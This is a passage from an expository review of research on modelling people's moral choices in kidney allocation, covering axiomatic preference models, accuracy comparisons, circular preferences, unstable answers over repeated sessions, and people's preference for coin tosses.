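2. **Weak transitivity.** The chance of choosing A over C follows from two other chances, those of A over B and of B over C, by a rule that is the same for all patients.
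3. **Codomain span.** For any patient and any chance strictly between 0 and 100%, some other patient exists against whom the first has exactly that chance. This is a technical condition that leaves no gaps in the range of chances.
4. **Noninteractive compositionality.** If two features of a patient change, the effect of both changes together follows from the effect of each alone.
5. **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** The fourth axiom holds as long as the condition features stay the same.

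The derivation of the additive form starts from the first three axioms, which imply that preferences add up on some scale. In the logistic case, that scale is the logarithm of the odds. If the odds of choosing A over B are 3 to 1, and the odds of choosing B over C are 2 to 1, then the odds of choosing A over C are 6 to 1, or a chance of about 86%. The odds multiply, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Any patient can serve as the reference, and everyone else's score is their position on this scale relative to that patient. The chance of choosing A over B then depends only on A's score minus B's.

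The fourth axiom splits the score into parts. If changing the dependents moves a patient up by 1 point and changing the waiting time moves her up by 0.6, changing both moves her up by 1.6. Repeating this for every feature gives a sum with one part per feature, and each part is an editing function:

score(x) = h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hd(xd)

Here d is the number of features, x1 is the patient's value on the first feature, and h1 is the editing function for that feature. Using the fifth axiom instead of the fourth lets the functions depend on the condition features. If every function is a straight line and the scale is logistic, the result is the ordinary logistic model.

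Cousins and colleagues call their axioms weaker than the classical ones, and point out that weak transitivity alone does not assume that a single score underlies a person's choices. However, their theorem shows that the first three axioms together do imply such a score. The additive form is also old, and statisticians call it a generalised additive model. The newer parts are the argument from axioms about choice, the restrictions on the functions, and the interpretation of each function as a step in someone's reasoning.

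### Tests on real and simulated people

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 15 participants from the first of Boerstler and colleagues' studies and 40 from the second, who had answered kidney questions over ten days. After they removed repeated questions and failed attention checks, the average participant had about 383 answers in the first study and 330 in the second. They also used the five simulated deciders based on the kidney interviews, DM1 to DM5, with 1,000 answers each. For each participant and simulated decider, they trained the model on a random 70% of the answers, had it predict the other 30%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

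They trained the two-stage model with two different loss functions. The first penalises the model more the lower the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The second, hinge loss, penalises it only if the score of the option the person chose doesn't exceed the other option's score by a large enough margin. The table shows the average share of correct predictions.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
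|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, probability-based | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Two-stage, hinge loss | .90 | .89 | .89 |
| Logistic regression | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | .87 | .84 | .88 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural-network score | .90 | .78 | .77 |

The logistic regression row uses the standard formula from the start of this section, a weighted sum of feature differences. The poor results in the last row are therefore not evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula itself. They may well come from the network, which has many more parameters to learn from the same few hundred answers.

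The two-stage model was as accurate as logistic regression on real people's choices in Study One and one percentage point more accurate in Study Two. Each person's test set in Study Two had about 99 answers, so the advantage was about one answer per person. The advantage was four points on the simulated deciders. Cousins and colleagues report that their model needed fewer training answers than the others to reach high accuracy, especially on the simulated deciders. This would matter in practice because few respondents will answer 300 questions.

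### DM1 and P4

DM1 gives one point to the patient with more life-years to gain, one to each patient with any dependents, and one to each patient who has waited more than 6 years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and chooses the patient who comes out ahead. Noise decides ties and overturns a one-point lead about 16% of the time, so no model could predict DM1 perfectly. The two-stage model reached 76% accuracy, logistic regression 74%, and the decision tree 68%.

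The learned functions matter more than the two-point gain because the researchers wrote DM1's rule and could compare the functions with it. As the rule requires, the function for dependents jumped between 0 and 1 dependents, and the function for waiting rose after 6 years. Logistic regression can only fit straight lines, so it showed neither cut-off.

Even so, the two-stage model cannot represent DM1 exactly. DM1 gives one point for more life-years, whether the difference is 5 years or 10. To match this, an editing function would have to score 20 life-years one point above 15 and 15 one point above 10. That would put 20 two points above 10, but DM1 gives a difference of only one point.

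The real example is a Study One participant whom Cousins and colleagues label P4, a different person from the interviewee with that label. According to the fitted model, P4 cared most about dependents and alcoholic drinks per day, and hardly at all about past crimes. Going from 0 to 1 dependent counted much more than going from 1 to 2, and extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression identified the important features but did not capture the larger effect of the first dependent or the interaction between dependents and extra decades of life. The decision tree captured both effects but did not show that past crimes hardly mattered.

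The two-stage model predicted P4's choices correctly 78% of the time, logistic regression 76% and the tree 70%. The first two results varied by 4 or 5 points across the random splits, more than the gap between them. P4's rule is unknown, unlike DM1's, so the fitted functions are a hypothesis about how P4 decides. Someone could test it by asking P4, or by showing P4 new pairs of patients who both have dependents and differ only in the decades they would gain.

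### What accuracy can show about faithfulness

Two models that both predict a person's choices correctly 90% of the time could describe quite different steps, so accuracy alone cannot show that a model is faithful to how the person decides. People also change their own answers, which limits how accurate any model can be and makes it harder for a better description to produce a better score.

The questions in Study One also limited how much accuracy logistic regression could lose by missing a cut-off. Patients had 0, 1 or 2 dependents, so someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents could choose differently from someone who counts them only when one patient has 1 and the other has 2. That happens in two of nine random pairs, or 22%, and in many of those the other features decide the choice. If logistic regression got one in ten of these pairs wrong because of the cut-off, it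 would lose about 2 points of accuracy, or two or three answers in a test set of 115. The study never compared 4 dependents with 1, where the model's prediction is furthest off.

The near-equal scores suggest only that a model with editing functions can predict as well as a weighted sum. They are not evidence that the real participants used the functions the model found, nor are they strong evidence for the weighted sum, though they would be unsurprising if most participants traded features off at fairly steady rates. The simulations show that the method can recover several kinds of cut-off when they exist, but the researchers chose simulated rules that mostly suited their model. A better test would be to fit both models to the same person's choices, find the pairs on which the models disagree most, and ask that person about those pairs.

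Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction without faithfulness may be enough for recommending films or products. In kidney allocation, they argue, there is no correct answer to check the model against, so the only way to validate it is for the person to examine how it decides. A respondent can look at a graph that gives equal points for one and two dependents and agree or object, but she could not do that with 231 network weights. Like Keswani and colleagues, they also cite people's expectation that a machine justify its moral decisions, and they add that a model of the wrong form may make serious errors on cases unlike its training data.

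One interviewee, P8, had raised the same worry about AI: "They don't think like me." Whether the graphs would reassure P8 is unknown. Cousins and colleagues say user studies are still needed to establish whether people understand and trust the fitted models.

### Three patients who beat one another

Any model that ranks patients by a single score has a limit that no amount of data can remove. Suppose a person decides by life-years when two patients differ by more than 3, and otherwise chooses the patient who has waited longer. Three patients are waiting:

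- P would gain 10 life-years and has waited 6 years.
- Q would gain 13 and has waited 4.
- R would gain 16 and has waited 2.

The person chooses P over Q and Q over R on waiting time, because gaps of 3 life-years are too small to count. They choose R over P on life-years, because that gap is 6. As with X, Y and Z earlier, no set of scores can reproduce these choices, since P would have to score both above and below R.

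If the person answered all three comparisons equally often and always followed her rule, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would give P, Q and R the same score, because each wins one comparison and loses one. The model would then predict a 50% chance of either choice in every comparison, even though she always makes the same choice in each.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes a general way to measure such conflicts. It splits a set of preferences into a linear part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. If scores explained the preferences fully, the log-odds of choosing P over Q, Q over R and R over P would add up to zero. If the person follows her rule 90% of the time, each of these is 2.2, the total is 6.6, and there is no linear part. Preferences can have a cyclic part even when they put the patients in a clear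 order. For example, if the log-odds were 2 for P over Q, 2 for Q over R and 1 for P over R, P would rank first and R last, but scores that matched the first two values would imply 4 for P over R.

This limit applies to the two-stage model as well as logistic regression. Adding a condition feature does not help, because each patient's score still depends only on that patient's features. The person's rule violates the weak transitivity axiom. Among patients who would gain 30, 20 and 10 life-years, the person is certain to choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third. Among P, Q and R, two equally certain preferences occur with the opposite third preference, so no single rule can derive the third preference from the other two.

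The limit depends on the higher score winning. Cousins and colleagues prove that any choices that satisfy complementarity can be modeled with one number per patient and some function of the difference, if the function can take any shape. For example, P could have the number 1, Q the number 2 and R the number 4, with the lower number winning when the difference is 1 or 2 and the higher number winning when it is 3. This reproduces the circle, but the numbers then only identify the pair and no longer measure how strong anyone's claim is.

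Decision trees and neural networks do not have this limit if they take both patients' features as separate inputs, as they did in these tests. They can learn any pattern of choices, including a circular one in which A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. But they may choose a different patient when the same two patients are entered in the opposite order.

Ignoring small gaps was one of the more common rules in the kidney interviews, so a model designed to represent people's heuristics excludes one that people reported. The simulations did not reveal this problem because none of the five deciders ignored small gaps. DM5, a tallier, came closest to revealing it, since tallying can also produce circular preferences. For example, if S has 20 life-years, 1 dependent and 2 years of waiting, T has 15, 0 and 8, and U has 10, 2 and 5, then S beats T, T beats U and U beats S, each on two of the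 three features. The two-stage model predicted better than both logistic regression and the neural network for every simulated decider except DM5.

### How often people's choices go in circles

Tversky's evidence for predictable circles in preference came from choices between gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of many datasets in which violations of transitivity were relatively rare. By contrast, *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the circles they observed reflected real preferences rather than noise.

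Noise makes circles hard to identify. In a passage that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober quote, Tversky observed that people often choose differently when they face the same options again, and suggested defining preference in terms of probability. Suppose someone truly ranks P first, Q second and R third, but makes a mistake in 10% of her answers. If she answers each comparison once, she will still produce a circle about 9% of the time. A researcher therefore has to repeat the comparisons and check whether the same circle recurs.

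Most kidney surveys would also miss the rule of ignoring small differences, because they rarely include patients whose differences would reveal it. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* describes Tversky's kind of test, which uses five gambles in which the chance of winning rises in small equal steps while the prize falls. A person who ignores small differences in the chance of winning chooses the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between distant ones. A kidney version could use five patients who gain 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22 life-years and have waited 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 years. If a respondent kept choosing the longer wait between neighbours and the larger gain between distant patients, a model that gives each patient a single score would describe her choices poorly.

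### Models that can reproduce the circle

Hüyük and colleagues built a model for people who take features in order and ignore small differences. For the most important consideration, it estimates three chances: that A is significantly better, that B is, and that the difference is too small to matter. Only in the third case does the next consideration come into play. The chance that A is significantly better has the familiar logistic form, with a threshold subtracted from the difference:

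1 / (1 + exp(−α(r(A) − r(B) − ε)))

Here r is the patient's score on that consideration, α is the person's consistency and ε is the threshold. In the example, life-years come first with a threshold of 3.5, and waiting comes second with a threshold of 0.5. If α is 6 for both, the model predicts that the person chooses P over Q 95% of the time, Q over R 95% of the time, and R over P almost always. The computer can learn the thresholds, the scores and the order of the considerations from the person's answers.

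The researchers applied this model to US liver allocation, using 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and about 2.45 million comparisons implied by who received each organ. They described each patient by need (based on expected survival without a transplant) and benefit (the extra survival a transplant would bring). In a single-score model, the trade-off was constant, with about 104 days of extra benefit offsetting 65 days of need. In the ordered model, need came first, and no amount of benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than about 65 days.

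Hüyük and colleagues note that the second description fits US practice better, because the system offered livers by medical need and doctors considered benefit afterwards, when deciding whether to accept. However, the data describe the whole system, so the order of need before benefit may come from its two steps, even if no individual reasoned that way.

Researchers who train language models on human preferences have met the same limit. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry score rules out circular preferences, and describes the General Preference Model as an alternative. This model compares two options directly and requires only that the advantage of A over B be the exact opposite of the advantage of B over A. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), it predicted deliberately circular preferences almost perfectly and did much better than a Bradley-Terry model.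 It would also fit her choices among P, Q and R, but it wouldn't show that she ignores gaps of 3 life-years or less. The thresholds in Hüyük and colleagues' model represent that rule directly, so their model seems the better choice if the aim is to be faithful to her reasoning.

### Whether a designer should want it

A model meant to describe how this person decides should include her circular preferences, because a model without them gets at least one of her three answers wrong. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms describe an ideal process, that real decisions sometimes violate transitivity, and that excluding the violations may align a machine with an idealised version of the person.

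A designer who has to allocate one kidney among P, Q and R has a different problem, because the person's rule doesn't name a winner. Whoever gets the kidney, she would have preferred to give it to one of the other two. If the software compared patients two at a time and kept the winner, the order of the comparisons would decide:

- Starting with P and Q, P wins and then loses to R, so R gets the kidney.
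- Starting with Q and R, Q wins and then loses to P, so P gets it.
- Starting with P and R, R wins and then loses to Q, so Q gets it.

No feature of the patients justifies starting with one pair rather than another. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites work by Peter Fishburn showing that a best option can exist without transitivity in a number of situations. There is a best option when a fourth patient beats all three, but not when only P, Q and R are waiting. An allocation rule should therefore not reproduce the circle, even if the model of the person does.

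Removing the cycle from her choices means contradicting at least one of them, and different methods contradict different ones. A weighted sum of life-years and waiting time always ranks Q in the middle, because each step from P to Q to R adds 3 life-years and takes away 2 years of waiting. If a year of waiting is worth more than 1.5 life-years, P comes first, which contradicts her choice of R over P. If it is worth less, R comes first, which contradicts her choices of P over Q and Q over R.

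Another repair sorts life-years into fixed bands, such as 10 to 14 and 15 to 19, and uses waiting time only within a band. The two-stage model can represent this. The ranking is then R, P, Q, which contradicts only her choice of Q over R. But bands have the same problem at their boundaries as the tiers in official policy.

Her reason for ignoring small gaps could help the designer choose between the repairs. If she distrusts small differences because estimates of life-years are imprecise, she might accept a weighted sum in which 3 years count for a little and 6 for more. If she thinks a few extra years should never outweigh a longer wait, she might prefer bands. The designer cannot infer her reason from the three choices alone, and would have to show her that they form a circle and ask which answer she would give up.

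## Judgments that change and cases people will not decide

A person can contradict herself even if her preferences are not circular. She may give a kidney to one patient, then choose the other when she sees the same pair a few days later, which researchers call response instability. She may also decline to choose. Both make it hard to learn her values from her answers.

### The same patients on different days

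Boerstler and colleagues measured response instability by showing people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for Study One, which described patients by four features, and 82 for Study Two, which used five. Each session had 60 pairs. Most were random, but six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers varied the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

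They defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched her more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient in 8 of 10 showings was 80% stable. The analysis covered the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers. On the pairs that divided participants, people departed from their usual choice in about 10% to 18% of answers on average. The spread around these averages was 14 to 15 percentage points, so people evidently differed a good deal in how often they changed.

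Few of the changes seem to have been misclicks. In Study Two, participants could go back before confirming each choice, and they did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. Choices were less stable on pairs that participants took longer over and found harder, and the evidence was strongest for difficulty. People also change their judgments in other moral cases. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their judgment about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

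Some of the same researchers then ran a larger study. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for five sessions of 60 pairs, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The extended version (2025) lists the features of these six pairs, and the table shows an easier and a harder one.

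| Feature | Easier pair, patient A | Easier pair, patient B | Harder pair, patient A | Harder pair, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Life-years gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years waiting | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | morbidly obese | normal | normal | underweight |
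| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Patient A leads only on life-years in the easier pair, while each patient leads on four features in the harder one. Across the six pairs, people departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The rates for the public may be higher, since people who return for a third session are probably more conscientious than those who drop out.

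### Changed answers and changed rules

A person can change her answer while her rule stays the same. Suppose she uses a weighted sum with some noise, and two patients' scores differ by only 0.2. Her choice is then nearly random, so if she judges the same pair twice, her answers will differ about half the time. She can also change her rule without changing her answer. In the earlier invented case under four rules, she may choose patient B by a weighted sum on Monday and by life-years alone on Friday.

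Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in the rule by fitting a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models choose between patients in 10,000 random pairs and measured the models' agreement beyond chance. Two models that agree on 80% of pairs, and would agree on 50% by chance, score (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

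This weak correlation is better evidence than the disagreement itself that people's rules change. Two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will differ even if the person's rule never changes, but noise alone should make them differ as much after two days as after a week.

The researchers also divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability, which produced four groups.

| Group | People | Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | What the models showed |
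|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | More stable | More stable | Few features, and fewer over time |
| C2 | 49 | More stable | Less stable | More features than C1 at first, then fewer |
| C3 | 55 | Less stable | More stable | Many features throughout |
| C4 | 153 | Less stable | Less stable | The most features, with shifting importance |

Because the cut is at the median, about half of the participants count as less stable however stable they are, so the size of C4 does not show how many people lack a settled rule. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is more than random noise because it rises with difficulty, the number of features a person uses and the time she takes, but noise could produce some of these links. If someone answered at random, her fitted weights would be small, spread over all eight features and different in each session. Every pair would look difficult for her, and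 she would be placed in C4. The measure of shifting importance also adds up changes between sessions, so it can only rise.

Prediction errors give a cleaner test of whether people's rules changed. For C4, a neural-network model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for C1. That gap alone could reflect noise, but noise would not make errors more frequent over time, as a changing rule should. When the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, the error rate for C4 grew with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of significance for the second. In the regression from the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?*, the first-session model's error rate for C4 started at about 24% and rose by a little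 under one percentage point with each doubling of the number of questions. Some people's rules therefore probably did change, though not by much over two weeks.

### How instability limits accuracy

If a person gives different answers to the same question, no model can predict all of them. The size of the limit depends on how often she slips. Suppose she has a fixed view that patient A should get the kidney, but each time she answers, she chooses B by mistake with probability e, independently of her other answers. Two answers disagree if she slips on exactly one of them, which has the probability

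e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

The best possible model always predicts A and is right with probability 1 − e. If 6% of her pairs of answers disagree, e is about 3% and the maximum accuracy is about 97%. If 20% disagree, e is about 11% and the maximum is about 89%.

Keswani and colleagues instead report the share of answers that differ from a person's own most frequent answer. This share, 6% to 20%, estimates e directly.

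| Figure | If it is how often two answers disagree | If it is how often an answer departs from the usual one |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | e ≈ 3%, ceiling 97% | e ≈ 6%, ceiling 94% |
| 20% | e ≈ 11%, ceiling 89% | e ≈ 20%, ceiling 80% |

The right-hand column applies to their six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues defined stability in the same way, so their 10% to 18% implies ceilings of about 90% to 82%. Even these ceilings are slightly too high, because a person's most frequent answer is partly luck when there are few repetitions. Someone who tossed a coin at every showing would have an e of 50%, but over ten showings the coin would usually favor one patient by chance, so the person would appear about 62% stable on average.

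The calculation assumes that her view is fixed. If she chose A throughout the first week and B throughout the second, she would be only 50% stable, yet a model that took the date into account could predict every answer. The calculation also assumes that slips are independent. If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it to be consistent, her answers will agree more often than if she judged the case afresh each time, and the estimated slip rate will be too low.

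Averaging disagreement rates over people can mislead too. Suppose half of the respondents never slip and the other half toss a coin. Two answers from the same person then disagree 25% of the time on average. Putting 25% into the formula gives e ≈ 15% and a ceiling of 85%. But the best model would match all of the first group's answers and half of the second's, so the true ceiling is 75%. Averaging how often each person departs from their own usual answer avoids this error, apart from the effect of luck.

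Each ceiling applies only to the pairs used to estimate it. Cousins and colleagues' models were about 90% accurate on other answers from Boerstler and colleagues' participants, which is possible because most random pairs are easier than the ones the researchers picked to divide people. The ceiling limits how well a model predicts answers, including slips. If someone prefers A but slips 20% of the time, a model that always chooses A will match only 80% of her answers, but it will match her view every time. A designer who wants her view should therefore not try to eliminate the model's remaining errors, and could instead ask her the hard questions several times. With a slip rate of 20%, the majority of five answers matches her view about 94% of the time.

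### Telling the causes apart

Repeating a question helps only if slips cause the changes in a participant's answers. Comparing answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart can show whether they do. If a participant slips 10% of the time and her view is fixed, two of her answers will disagree 18% of the time, however far apart they are. If her view reverses between the first week and the second, answers from the same session will still disagree 18% of the time, but answers from different weeks will disagree 82% of the time. Study Two and the larger study both asked each repeated pair twice per session, so their data would allow this comparison.

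People can also learn what they think by deliberating, as the four kidney interviewees who changed their minds may have done. Someone who has learned this way should switch once and then keep the new answer. To check, the researcher could show her both answers without saying which came later, and ask which she stands by and why. If she picks the later answer and gives a reason that also explains her other recent choices, she has probably changed her mind.

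Tiredness and learning can both lead people to use fewer features over time, as C1 and C2 did, and Keswani and colleagues leave open which it was. The sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart on average, so ordinary fatigue should have worn off in between, but boredom with the task might not have. Giving some participants shorter sessions would help test this. If they kept using more features than the others, the length of the task was part of the cause. It would also help to ask people which features they left out. In the extended version, the self-reported importance of features differed most from the fitted importance in the two groups with the more stable answers, apparently because these people relied on few features but described more as relevant. Some may have meant to use features that they had dropped.

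Some people fill in missing information differently each time. A respondent who reads "two dependents" may picture toddlers on one day and teenagers on another. Keswani and colleagues report that six of their 20 interviewees were unsure of some judgments and said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients. A researcher can test for this by giving the dependents' ages to a random half of the respondents. If that half changes its answers less often than the other half, the missing ages caused some of the changes.

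A person may also switch heuristics while still caring about the same things. The three-pair test from the section on collecting judgments can detect such a switch if the researcher repeats it in every session. If the person answers B, C, E twice in one session and A, C, E twice in the next, they have probably switched from a weighted sum to tallying, because random slips would rarely produce the same pattern twice in a row.

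Finally, she may think the two patients have equal claims, so that neither answer goes against her view. The researcher can test for a tie by slightly improving one patient's case. If the claims are tied and she answers most other pairs consistently, a few extra life-years for A should make her choose A nearly every time. If she still alternates when A would gain ten more years than before, a tie is an unlikely explanation. She may be unable to compare the two claims, or she may be ignoring life-years.

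### Which answers a model should learn from

Researchers have built training methods that address some of these causes. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, treats reversed preferences in language models' training data as corruption that the method has to withstand. This makes sense for slips, but it would also discount the answers of someone who had changed her mind. Son and colleagues, whom Keswani and colleagues cite, give more weight to the latest answers. This suits a change of mind but, like active learning, does not suit tiredness.

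A method therefore has to assume why a judgment changed. Keswani and colleagues want models to follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as lapses of attention. They conclude that researchers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone, even over several sessions, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. For people who weigh many features afresh in each case, they suggest pointing out inconsistent answers. The person could then correct a slip, but might also settle on one answer only to appear consistent.

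### When people prefer a coin toss

Most surveys force respondents to choose a patient, so someone who thinks the choice should be left to chance has no way to say so. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what difference this makes. They asked 15 kidney questions of two groups. One group of 60 people had to choose, and the other group of 62 could also say "flip a coin". That group took the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. (Language models, by contrast, seldom take such an option.)

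A researcher might drop the coin tosses or count each one as half a vote for each patient, but both methods misrepresented what people do when they have to choose. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each question received 83% of the votes. In the group that could toss a coin, the figure was 89% with the tosses dropped and 77% with them split. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who tossed a coin would have chosen the more popular patient if forced, so they had a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

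McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred a coin toss when that was an option. A model trained on the forced choices would learn to rank the patient who drank more second every time, although most participants did not think one drink should decide who got the kidney.

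The researchers then compared five models of when people prefer a coin toss, drawing on explanations from psychology and philosophy. People may toss a coin because the two options are too similar to tell apart, because neither is good enough to want, because both are so attractive that they want to avoid the distress of giving one up, or because each is better in some respect, which creates a conflict. The researchers also included, for completeness, a model in which people toss a coin when the patients are very different, though this has little intuitive appeal.

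All five give a score to each possible answer, including the coin, and a higher score makes that answer more likely. In the small-difference model, the score for choosing a patient is her lead over the other patient, and the score for the coin is a fixed threshold. Suppose A scores 2.4, B scores 2.6 and the threshold is 0.5. The scores for the three answers are then −0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for the coin. To turn scores into chances, the model takes exp of each score, as in the logistic formula, and divides by the total:

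- A: 0.82 / 3.69 = 22%
- B: 1.22 / 3.69 = 33%
- Coin: 1.65 / 3.69 = 45%

If B's score rises to 3.8, the chance of a coin toss falls to 28% and B's chance rises to 68%.

For the main test, each participant judged 40 random pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. One group of 132 could toss a coin instead of choosing, and another 132 had to choose. The researchers left out 26 people in the first group who never used the coin. They fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table shows how many people each model fitted best.

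| Model | When the person prefers a coin toss | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced to choose (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The two scores are close | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | The two scores are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Two weak claims | Both scores are low | 8 | 1 |
| Two strong claims | Both scores are high | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
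| Standard logistic model | No special condition | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | At a fixed rate | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | Any pattern it can learn | 30 | 61 |

No model was clearly best. With the coin allowed, the small-difference model fitted the most people of the five, 27%, followed by the strong-claims model with 21%. The neural network was best for 28%, but for the median person it predicted slightly worse than random answers, which suggests it had learned the quirks of its 20 training answers. Even the good models were far from certain, with the small-difference model typically giving about a 43% probability to the answer the person chose, compared with 33% for a random guess among three.

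Each person's models were tested on only 20 answers, so small differences in fit could easily change which model came first. The forced group adds little evidence about why people are undecided, because the small-difference and large-difference models predicted its answers equally well for the median person. The results are still evidence against the common assumption that people are undecided only when two patients are nearly equal. Some people seem to choose the coin flip when both patients have a strong claim.

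### What a designer can do with undecided cases

A lottery is a good way to settle a real tie. McElfresh and colleagues note that many philosophers accept a coin toss when two options are equal in value. It is quick, favours nobody, and keeps a trivial difference, such as one drink a week, from deciding who gets a kidney. But people also toss coins to avoid a painful choice or the responsibility for it, and these reasons don't apply to software. If respondents tossed a coin for these reasons, software that copied them could, half the time, deny a kidney to the patient they thought had the better claim.

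A designer also has to decide which patients enter the lottery. Suppose three patients score 2.5, 2.25 and 2.0, and the policy treats gaps under 0.3 as ties. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first does not tie with the third. One solution is to include only patients who score less than 0.3 below the highest score, which leaves the third patient out. This creates a cut-off with the same boundary problem as the tier systems.

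Some cases may be better referred to a person, such as those where the fitted model's prediction is uncertain or where respondents said that the claims conflict. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 wanted cautious use of AI in kidney allocation with substantial human oversight. However, referral takes time, and a transplant team has only an hour to respond to an offer. For organs from deceased donors, a committee could decide in advance how to handle each type of hard case. In kidney exchange, reviewing individual cases may be more practical if the operations can wait.

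Referring a case to a human reviewer does not guarantee a considered answer. If she would reverse herself 20% of the time on such a case, the decision is partly random, even though nobody acknowledges it as a lottery. If three reviewers share a view but each independently departs from it 20% of the time, their majority vote would match that view about 90% of the time. If they hold different views, the outcome depends on who is on duty.

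A request for more information makes sense when a missing fact could change the decision. For example, a reviewer might favour the patient with dependents if the children were small, and the other patient if they were grown up, so she needs to know the children's ages. If she would make the same choice either way, asking only causes delay. A designer can find out which facts matter by asking undecided respondents what they would want to know, then checking whether they still toss a coin once they know it. The designer will have to refuse some requests, because people may ask about a patient's income or religion, which US matching excludes.

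## Which simplifications a machine should keep

Suppose a respondent considers only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. A designer could copy this rule into the software, or replace it with the number of dependents on the assumption that the respondent was only simplifying. She could also keep the rule because she thinks simple rules often do better than elaborate ones, or decide that a respondent's rule, simple or not, should not set policy. People have argued for all four positions, and the right choice may differ from rule to rule.

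### Copying the person's rule

The main argument for copying people's simplifications concerns trust. Cousins and colleagues warn that a model that misrepresents how people decide undermines intrinsic trust, which is based on how a system reaches its decisions. People can also trust a system because of its record, as they do a weather forecast that has usually been right. There is no such record for the moral part of kidney allocation, so patients deciding whether to trust the software can only consider its reasoning.

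Another reason to copy a respondent's rule is that a designer who repairs it may replace the respondent's moral view with her own, and the respondent may never find out. P18, for instance, could not bring themselves to weigh one bereaved child against two, but a model that counted children would make that comparison on P18's behalf. Even a formal defect in a rule does not settle whether to repair it. Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as partly prescriptive, yet say that violating them is not necessarily a critical failure of human reasoning.

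These arguments make a clearer case for machines that explain their decisions honestly than for machines that copy human heuristics. People expect a machine to justify its moral decisions as fully as a human would, but software could do that by accurately describing its own steps, even where they differ from the respondent's.

Some of the kidney interviewees did not want a machine that copied their judgments either. Keswani and colleagues report that P12, P14 and P16 felt conflicted about using features they thought they were biased towards, and imagined that an AI could be more objective. One such bias was valuing dependents because of one's own experience as a parent. A machine that copied their judgments faithfully could reproduce the biases they hoped it would remove. P3 liked leaving the "cold math" to a computer and not having to feel guilty about the result.

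### Correcting the rule

Some shortcuts defeat the purpose of the person who uses them. Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, although it was nearly twice as dangerous. When the choice was simply between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people took the smaller one. One explanation is that they were applying a rule against rewarding betrayal, which makes sense for judging people, such as a dishonest babysitter, but not for judging airbags.

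Sunstein (2005) holds that moral heuristics are pervasive and produce moral errors, and that people can identify these errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. People typically err by applying a good rule where the reason for it no longer holds. A survey respondent deciding who gets a kidney might put younger patients first because they tend to have more years to gain, and then do so even when an older patient would gain more. On this view, a designer who copied her rule into a machine would also copy her mistake.

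A more ambitious correction aims at idealised judgment, meaning what a person would decide under better conditions. Keswani and colleagues cite Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal for an artificial moral advisor, which draws on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imagined judge who knows all the relevant facts and has no bias. To remove a respondent's mistakes while preserving her values, the designer of a kidney allocation system might try to predict what she would say if she were rested, well informed and able to keep every feature in mind.

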